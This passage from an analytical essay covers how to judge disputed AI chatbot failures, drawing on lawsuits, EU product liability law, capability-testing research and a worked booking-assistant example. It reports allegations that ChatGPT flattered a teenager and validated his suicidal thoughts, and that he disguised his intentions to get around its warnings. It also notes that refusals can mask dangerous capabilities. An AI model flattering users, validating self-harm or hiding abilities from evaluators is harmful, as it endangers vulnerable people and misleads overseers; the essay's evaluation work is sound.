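OpenAI's objection is much stronger against another claim, that ordinary readers could use ChatGPT as a free substitute for the newspaper. *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2024) quotes the company's motion, which dismissed the idea that the public might copy the tester's "aberrant activity". Hardly anyone would cancel a subscription to read the Times that way if it really took tens of thousands of attempts to get a few articles, though more people might if prompting ChatGPT with an article's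 opening sentence was often enough to get the text.

Techdirt's *OpenAI’s Motion To Dismiss Highlights Just How Weak NYT’s Copyright Case* argues that liability for output that copies an article should fall almost entirely on the person who wrote the prompt, just as we blame a reckless driver rather than the carmaker. The comparison fits a user who gets ChatGPT to copy an article and then publishes it better than it fits the Times, which was trying to find out what OpenAI had already done with its articles. The Times was more like a safety tester, who crashes cars on purpose and isn't blamed for the faults this reveals.

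OpenAI asked the court to dismiss only some of the claims, and only part of the main claim, which was about direct copying. In April 2025 the court let the main copyright claims continue. At that stage a judge asks whether a claim could succeed if the plaintiff's version of the facts is true, so the ruling didn't settle whether the prompts were contrived.

### The misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

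Adam Raine, a California high school student, died by suicide in 2025 at 16. His family sued OpenAI for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT told him his suicidal thoughts were valid and later gave him information that contributed to his death. They also accuse OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, the model he used, despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

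OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told it he had had suicidal thoughts years before he first used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that OpenAI's lawyers also said he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around the warnings. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes the company's filing, which attributes the harm at least partly to "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm.

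The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, answered that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). All of these statements are the parties' own claims, and no court had made findings about them at the time.

OpenAI's defence combines several arguments that could succeed or fail separately. Whether ChatGPT contributed to the death is a question of causation, which doesn't depend on the terms of use. Even if Raine broke those terms, that wouldn't show that the product was safe. "Unforeseeable use" is the hardest argument to defend, because a company that prohibits a use and trains its chatbot to refer people to crisis services has evidently thought about that use. OpenAI might still argue that it could not have foreseen the particular way he got around the safeguards.

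The figure of 100 referrals is also hard to interpret alone. It is evidence that a safeguard worked many times, and it may matter a great deal to a jury. But it doesn't show what ChatGPT wrote in its other replies, or whether it kept discussing the subject after detecting the danger. OpenAI complained that the family had quoted only selected parts of the conversations, which is a fair objection to any argument from excerpts. The company gave the court the full transcripts, but they are under seal, so outsiders can't use them to decide which account is more accurate.

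The rulings since then have been mostly about procedure. The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order of 3 February, grouped the Raine case with other suits against OpenAI so that one court could manage them together. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) puts the total at twelve. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT was unreasonably dangerous and, among other things, reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the plaintiffs' summary of the cases but cautions that it is a "partisan presentation".

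In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a related suit over two other deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found that the California cases would not resolve every issue in that suit. Neither he nor the judge who grouped the California cases decided whether anyone had misused ChatGPT or whether it had contributed to a death. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December 2026 that the families were still pursuing their claims in San Francisco.

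### Europe's rule on foreseeable misuse

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) deals with misuse more explicitly. It replaces a 1985 product liability law and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful, so an injured person doesn't have to prove negligence, as Walters had to. It counts software as a product, and its preamble lists AI systems as an example.

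The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how the maker presents the product, who it is for and how people can reasonably be expected to use it. The directive's preamble says the standard is what the public at large may expect, not what one particular person expected. Cason, by contrast, asked about a reader with Riehl's knowledge. The preamble also separates safety from "fitness for use", so a chatbot wouldn't be defective merely because it can't solve the Tower of Hanoi.

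Foreseeable use includes some misuse. The preamble's examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. By that reasoning, a company that offers a health chatbot to the public should expect people to leave out symptoms, as many did in the Oxford experiment. The company couldn't avoid liability with a long list of warnings, because a warning alone doesn't make an otherwise defective product safe. It couldn't exclude liability in its terms of use either.

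The user's conduct still matters at two separate stages. The court first asks whether the product was safe enough for the ways people could be expected to use it. If it wasn't, and the injured person was also at fault, the court may reduce the compensation or refuse it. Someone else's contribution to the harm does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. Blaming the prompt tends to merge these stages by treating any user mistake as proof that the product was safe enough.

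Injured people must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They often can't see how an AI system works, so the Directive eases the burden of proof. If a manufacturer refuses to disclose evidence the court has required, the court must presume a defect. It must also presume one after an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

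A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence would be difficult to use for a chatbot's invented facts, because the warnings that chatbot companies give users, including the one that helped OpenAI in Georgia, would be evidence that the problem was known.

The Directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover damage to reputation or financial loss alone, so Moffatt couldn't have used it to recover an airfare. Such claims have to rely on other laws.

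Courts will also have to decide how far the Directive applies to what a chatbot writes. The preamble says that "information", such as the contents of media files and e-books, is not a product. A company might argue that a dangerous answer from its chatbot is only information. An injured user could reply that the software produced the answer while running, which an e-book doesn't do. The preamble gives this reply some support, because it says that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm.

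### What carries over to disputes outside court

People arguing about a chatbot online could borrow the idea of foreseeable use. They would ask mainly whether the maker should have expected prompts like the user's, rather than whether the prompt was perfect. This idea helps in judging claims about a product's reliability, but not claims about what a model can do at its best.

People judging a disputed output could also consider, as courts do, what the reader had reason to believe. A specific warning can make it unreasonable to rely on an answer, but it doesn't make a wrong answer correct. Anyone who offers an excuse should also have to support it. Air Canada said that its contract protected it but didn't produce the terms, so the tribunal rejected the defence.

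The outcome of a lawsuit is a poor guide to whether an AI system works well. Walters lost partly because nobody had believed the accusation and he had suffered no damage, but a tester checking ChatGPT's summary would still have marked it wrong. The standard of proof also differs. Rivers needed only to find Moffatt's account more likely than not, which is reasonable when somebody has to bear a loss of a few hundred dollars, but being 51% sure that a model lacks an ability would be a weak research finding.

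The tenant's chance of recovering the lost month's rent could depend on whose chatbot gave the wrong answer. If a chatbot on the landlord's own website said 3 March was early enough, the tenant would have a claim much like Moffatt's. In a claim against the maker of a general chatbot with clear warnings, the tenant would have more trouble showing that it was reasonable to rely on the answer, since anyone can count days on a calendar. The new European law wouldn't help in either case, because the tenant lost only money.

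## Criteria for deciding whether an output was a failure

People who argue about AI outside court have no judge, so they need criteria that both sides could accept before they know which side the result will favor. The table compares the disputes so far, except lawsuits in which no court has ruled on the facts.

| Dispute | Claim | Defence | What retesting found | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
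| Linda problem | People break a basic rule of probability | The wording misled them | Clearer wording removed some errors | Wrong answers, and unreliability with some wordings |
| GPT-3 and the juice | GPT-3 learns only correlations between words | Bad prompt | A longer prompt worked, and a newer version did better | Wrong answers and unreliability |
| Car wash | Models can't handle a simple errand | Unclear question | Extra facts helped a little, a reasoning structure a lot | Wrong answers, and unreliability for most models tested |
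| Apple's puzzles | Models lack general reasoning | No room for the answer, or no solution | Models still failed at solvable sizes with enough room | Wrong answers, and unreliability in long unaided procedures |
| ChatGPT Health | It misses half of emergencies | Unrealistic format | Other models missed more in free text. Nobody has retested the product in conversation | Wrong answers, and unreliability with an asthma patient if the answer key is right |
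| Voting in 2024 | Half of the answers are inaccurate | Testers used the API | Two public chatbots avoided answering, and two still had faults | Wrong answers, and unreliability of the models tested |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Models are weak at expert questions | Wrong answer key | Experts disputed about 15% of the answers | Most of the wrong answers from 2025 |
| Image bet | Image models can't combine the parts of a scene | Ordinary progress will fix it | GPT-4o drew all five scenes in 2025 | Wrong pictures in 2022 |
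| Erdős problems | GPT-5 solved ten open problems (a claimed success) | Searching the literature is hard too | The solutions were already in print | None of the four, but the claim of success failed |
| AlphaChip | It does worse than older methods | The test left out pre-training | It usually lost with pre-training too | Unreliability, on public designs |
| Air Canada | The airline must pay | The customer should have checked | No retest | Wrong answer and responsibility |
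| Walters v. OpenAI | OpenAI must pay | The reader had been warned | No retest | Wrong answer |

Broad claims about what a system can't do held up worst, usually because they were based on tests of something much narrower. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed ways to avoid this mistake.

### Giving people and machines a fair test

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) wants researchers to check whether something is preventing a machine from showing a human ability before they decide that it lacks that ability. Babies, for example, seem to know nothing about gravity when they drop their toys, but in experiments they stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that babies do know about gravity and lack only the motor control to show it.

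One way to compare a machine with people is to give the machine human limits. Image-recognition programs can mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the picture that are too small for people to see. Some researchers took this as proof that the programs process images very differently from us. Elsayed and colleagues looked for changes that would still fool the programs after the picture had passed through a model of the human retina. Those changes made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.

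Researchers can also test people under constraints similar to the machine's. One program confidently labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone showed people such patterns with a few labels from the list, people chose the program's label more often than chance would predict. The label was still wrong, but the mistake was less bizarre than it had seemed.

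Sometimes a fair test requires different tasks. Nobody would study how rats and people learn from rewards by paying both in dollars.

A failure is much stronger evidence that an ability is missing if it persists after the test is adjusted for the subject's other limitations. Chimpanzees can't make the sounds of English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead, and he still didn't learn its grammar. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network did no better than chance after a million. Firestone considered the usual alternative explanations for the networks' failure and found that none applied. He accepts that another test might still reveal the ability, but thinks far fewer alternative explanations remain.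 His conclusion covers only networks of that design, which are much older than today's models.

A comparison can also be unfair because people received more instruction than the models did. In "The keys that the man by the doors holds are rusty", the verb "are" has to agree with "keys", several words earlier. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled difficult sentences of this kind better than language models did. But Millière and Rathkopf explain that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompt, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than anyone had tried on people.

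The original comparison was unfair whether the examples taught the models the skill or revealed that they already had it. The training given to the people could have taught them the skill too.

Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance to models in only one direction, readily suspecting that a model passed a test without having the ability but seldom that it failed despite having it. A model that has the ability can still fail for reasons that include an unsuitable task and too little computation. For example, one experimental model could repeat its internal processing before answering. It had to complete a sentence by naming what was "too big" when someone putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars. After a few repetitions the model favored "jars", and after more it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks".

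They also object to dismissing an ability because a machine does the task differently from a person. A model with a general method for addition can add, even if no person would use that method, but a model that has only memorized a huge table of sums can't, because it will fail on a sum outside the table. This rule is sensible, and researchers can apply it without looking inside the model, by trying new sums. Looking inside can give stronger evidence, but van Duijn and colleagues point out that it requires access to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Most such research is therefore on small models and narrow tasks.

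When AI is compared with people, human performance needs checking too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Cameron Buckner, warns against judging machines by an inflated idea of what people can do. Testing people on the same questions, as Wunderlich did with the car wash question, corrects for this.

### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from a definition of capability that they think most AI researchers implicitly use. On this definition, a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least some conditions, such as when given a particular prompt.

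A model can reliably give the right answer without doing the task. For example, a model told to reply "57" to everything will answer 23 + 34 correctly every time without adding. Harding and Sharadin therefore require that the model succeed when it "tries", by which they mean only that doing the task is the best explanation of its output. A tester can check this by varying the question. The answer should change when a relevant detail changes, such as 23 to 24, but not when an irrelevant one does, such as "plus" to "and".

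Their definition covers a model's general abilities, but the same test can be used for a particular product. A product whose filter blocked every harmful output could not produce one, although the model inside it still could. Likewise, someone who has memorized an auction house's vases can spot the forgeries there without being able to spot forgeries in general.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a behavior as a capability only if it survives small changes of wording, and separates abilities that a prompt can bring out from those that need further training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines a capability as a probability of success within a computing budget. A probability close to zero counts as inability, and one above a chosen threshold counts as reliable ability.

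### Can anyone show that a model lacks a capability?

Gwern's principle that one working prompt proves an ability made it hard to show that a model lacks one. Fair testing makes this even harder, because each obstacle researchers discover is another possible explanation for a failure.

The two sides can limit this problem by agreeing on the prompts beforehand. Suppose they run ten prompts 30 times each and the model never succeeds. At the 95% confidence level, its average success rate across those prompts is below 1%, although any single prompt could still work up to about 10% of the time, because each was run only 30 times. The critic can then say that the model almost never succeeds with these ten prompts, but this doesn't prove inability under all conditions.

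Harding and Sharadin's test also excludes prompts that contain the answer, if the two sides choose the test in advance. But it handles failures poorly, because it tells evaluators to discard outputs that the model produced without "trying". Consider a model that recommends walking whatever the errand. Its answer doesn't change when the errand does, so by their test it isn't trying to plan the errand, and evaluators would discard all its mistakes. But the critics were complaining that the model ignores the errand. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of questions. Evaluators should also publish the share of outputs they discarded, because a model that rarely attempts a task is unreliable at it.

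The two sides also need to agree on whether a model already had an ability that appears only after retraining. By the definition in *The Master Key Hypothesis*, it did not. Harding and Sharadin think that if very little training brings the ability out, the model probably had it already. Both views are reasonable, so a defender shouldn't be able to choose between them after seeing the result.

### Do benchmarks measure what they claim to?

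Even a fair test may measure the wrong thing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 AI benchmarks from leading conferences, with the help of 29 expert reviewers, to assess how well the benchmarks support the claims people make with them. Only 16% of the benchmark articles used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results, and only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

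More than a quarter of the benchmarks used at least some questions because they were easy to obtain, which can distort a score. For example, questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use convenient numbers, so a model's results won't predict how it handles awkward numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured answer format, and following the format can be difficult in itself. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries.

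They also recommend studying the mistakes. In one study they cite, the best scores came from responses that the models seldom gave, which showed that the models could do the tasks well but were unlikely to. A single score would not have shown whether the models could not do the tasks or could do them only unreliably.

When two reviewers read the same article for the review, they agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), which publicized the review, was a little too harsh in reporting that around half of the benchmarks aimed to measure abstract ideas without clearly defining them. In the review, 78.2% of the articles gave a definition, and although 47.8% of those definitions were contested, a contested definition can still be clear.

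One check is to use several tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should give similar results, which should differ from the results of tests of other abilities. If a model does well on five mathematics tests and badly on a sixth, the sixth may be measuring something else.

### The criteria in order

These proposals and the disputes in the table suggest eight steps. The first three don't require running the system again and can sometimes settle a dispute.

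1. Name the claim. Say whether the complaint is about a wrong answer, unreliability, a missing capability or responsibility. Otherwise one side may rebut a claim that the other never made, as "works for me" did in the tenant's thread.

2. Fix a defensible standard before seeing the results. It should say what counts as a right answer, how to count refusals and how many errors the use can bear. Anyone can find a standard that fits a known result. But agreeing early isn't enough if the standard is bad, so it should also convince an expert who doesn't know how the system answered.

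3. Check that the task can be done from the information given. Show the exact input to a few competent people who haven't heard about the dispute. If they can answer, the user probably didn't leave out anything essential. If they can't, an expert should check whether the answer follows from the input at all, because a machine may manage a task that people find too hard. If it doesn't follow, the right response is to ask or to say so.

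4. Match the test conditions to the claim. Test unreliability with ordinary messages, and inability with the best prompts and tools available. Comparing conditions can also locate a problem. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes testing a model first without help, then with correct answers to the earlier steps, and then with wrong ones. If correct answers to the earlier steps fix the final result, the model's trouble began with those steps.

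5. Report rates, with the number of runs and of different questions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed question as an observation, not a diagnosis, because it may come from chance, ambiguous wording or a program that misread the answer.

6. Require an excuse to predict a new result, as Google's excuse about pre-training did, because one that predicts nothing can survive any evidence. Whoever blames the test should say roughly how many failures would disappear if somebody repaired it. Critics' explanations should meet the same requirement.

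7. Allow only fixes that are available to someone who doesn't know the answer. People usually consult an AI system because they lack the answer, so they can't write a prompt that points to it. The fix should also work on questions that nobody used while developing it.

8. Apply the same rules to successes. *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, a newsletter post by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, describes a system that identified skin cancers in photographs partly by noticing rulers, which appeared less often beside harmless growths. It got the right answers for a reason that would be useless in a clinic that photographs everything with a ruler. A critic who demands repeated runs and fair conditions before accepting a success should accept a failure only on the same terms, and a defender should do the reverse.

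### A worked case: the school visit

Suppose a museum in Leeds uses an AI assistant to enter school visits in its calendar. A teacher in Bradford emails asking to visit on 04/05/2027, which in Britain means 4 May, but the assistant enters 5 April. The manager complains that the assistant is unreliable and "can't read British dates", and the vendor replies that the date was ambiguous. Staff then give the assistant the same email 40 times, and it enters 5 April 12 times.

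The manager has made claims about both unreliability and capability. Before testing further, the two sides agree that 4 May is right, that 5 April is wrong, and that replies asking the teacher a question will be counted separately. The museum can tolerate wrong dates in at most 1% of its bookings, because nobody checks the calendar. The email gave the school's address, and ten receptionists from other museums all read the date as 4 May, so the assistant had enough information and its 12 answers were wrong. If the teacher had left out the address, the assistant should have asked which date was meant.

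The two sides then run more tests, in which the assistant never asks a question:

| Test | Runs | Wrong dates |
|---|---|---|
| Original email | 40 | 12 |
| Same email with "4 May 2027" | 40 | 0 |
| Same email from a school in Chicago (right answer 5 April) | 40 | 27 |
| 100 other emails with ambiguous dates | 100 | 21 |
| Original email, with a new instruction | 40 | 2 |
| Chicago email, with the new instruction | 40 | 3 |
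| 100 further emails, with the new instruction | 100 | 3 |

If the company is right that ambiguous dates caused the errors, writing out the month should remove them. It does, so ambiguity was the cause. But British teachers will go on writing dates in figures, so the ambiguity doesn't excuse the errors.

For the original email, the error rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence range of about 17% to 47%. The 21% rate for 100 different emails is a better guide, because the 30% comes from only one email. A date in figures is ambiguous if the day is 12 or lower and differs from the month, which is true of 132 days a year, or 36%. If a quarter of teachers use figures and visits are spread evenly over the year, about 9% of bookings have an ambiguous date. The assistant would get 21% of those wrong, or 1.9% of all bookings. At the low end of the confidence range for the 21% rate, it would get 1.2% of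 all bookings wrong, which is still above the museum's limit. The manager is right that the assistant is unreliable for this use.

To test the claim about capability fairly, the company adds this instruction to the prompt: "Work out from the sender's address which date order they use, and ask if you can't tell." Anyone could write that without having seen the emails. Adding "The visit is on 4 May" would give away the answer, and "read the day first" would do the step that the manager says the assistant can't do. With the new instruction, the assistant gets 38 of 40 runs right for Bradford and 37 of 40 for Chicago, so it can do the task.

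Without the instruction, the assistant entered 4 May in 28 runs for the Bradford email and 27 for the Chicago email, so it was apparently ignoring the address. Its 28 right answers for Bradford came from a tendency to read the day first, and were not evidence that it could work out the sender's date order.

With the instruction, the assistant gets 3% of the new emails wrong, and the top of the confidence range is 8.5%. Even at that rate, only about 0.8% of all bookings would be on the wrong day, which the museum can accept. Whether the company owes anything for the earlier mistakes depends on what it promised, but anyone who sells a booking assistant in Britain should expect dates in the British format.

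### When the criteria conflict

A standard can turn out to be wrong after both sides have accepted it. If the receptionists had misread an address, keeping the agreed answer would preserve a mistake, but changing it would let the losing side look for other corrections that favor it. The best compromise is to publish the score under both the original and corrected standards, and to correct every answer with the same fault, whichever side gains.

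A test that isolates one skill may not reflect ordinary use. A real email to the museum may mention the class size and a child's allergy as well as the date. Removing those details makes the test a better measure of whether the AI can read dates but a worse predictor of how well it will handle bookings. Which matters more depends on the claim being tested. Harding and Sharadin similarly accept that a test can be valid for one purpose but not another.

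A fair comparison of models can mean giving every model the same prompts or giving each model the prompt that suits it best. Liang and colleagues took the first approach in HELM, a large set of benchmarks, because they regarded prompts as part of how users behave. Harding and Sharadin prefer the second, since the same prompt can handicap one model more than another. The museum should use the same prompts for every model if its staff will write the same messages whichever product it buys. A researcher comparing abilities should look for the best prompt for each model, but should spend equal effort on each search, because otherwise a model might score higher only because its tester tried more prompts.

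### Who has to prove what

People often have to decide before anyone has run enough tests. Someone who complains of a wrong answer needs only the output and a defensible standard for judging it. Someone who says that a model can't do a task should have to show that it fails under good conditions. A company that wants people to rely on its system should have to show that the system is reliable enough, because the company knows the settings and holds the records, while its users usually suffer from the mistakes.

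The amount of proof needed depends on what errors cost. Suppose that a wrong booking costs the museum £200, and that a member of staff can check a booking for £1 and will catch any mistake. Checking pays for itself if more than one booking in 200, or 0.5%, is wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is lower than that, the company would need 598 bookings in a row without a mistake, which is feasible. If a mistake cost £20,000, as one might in a hospital, the company would need about 60,000 cases in a row without a mistake. Few companies could run that many realistic cases after every update, so for costly errors the sensible default is to keep the human check.

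Caution can also do harm. If the museum's staff get 3% of dates wrong when they enter bookings by hand, refusing an assistant that gets 1.9% wrong would lead to more wrong dates. The company should therefore have to show that its system is better than whatever people would otherwise use, at a cost they can accept, but not that it is perfect.

The burden of proof shifts when the capability is dangerous. A developer that says its model can't help someone make a biological weapon is claiming inability and should have to show it. Refusals are weak evidence, because safety training may change how often a model attempts something without removing the ability. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harmful capabilities a single success may be cause for concern, even if the model usually fails. The seventh step should also be set aside here. An attacker may be an expert who already knows part of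 the answer, so the developer's testers should be allowed to give the model the hints that such an expert could give.
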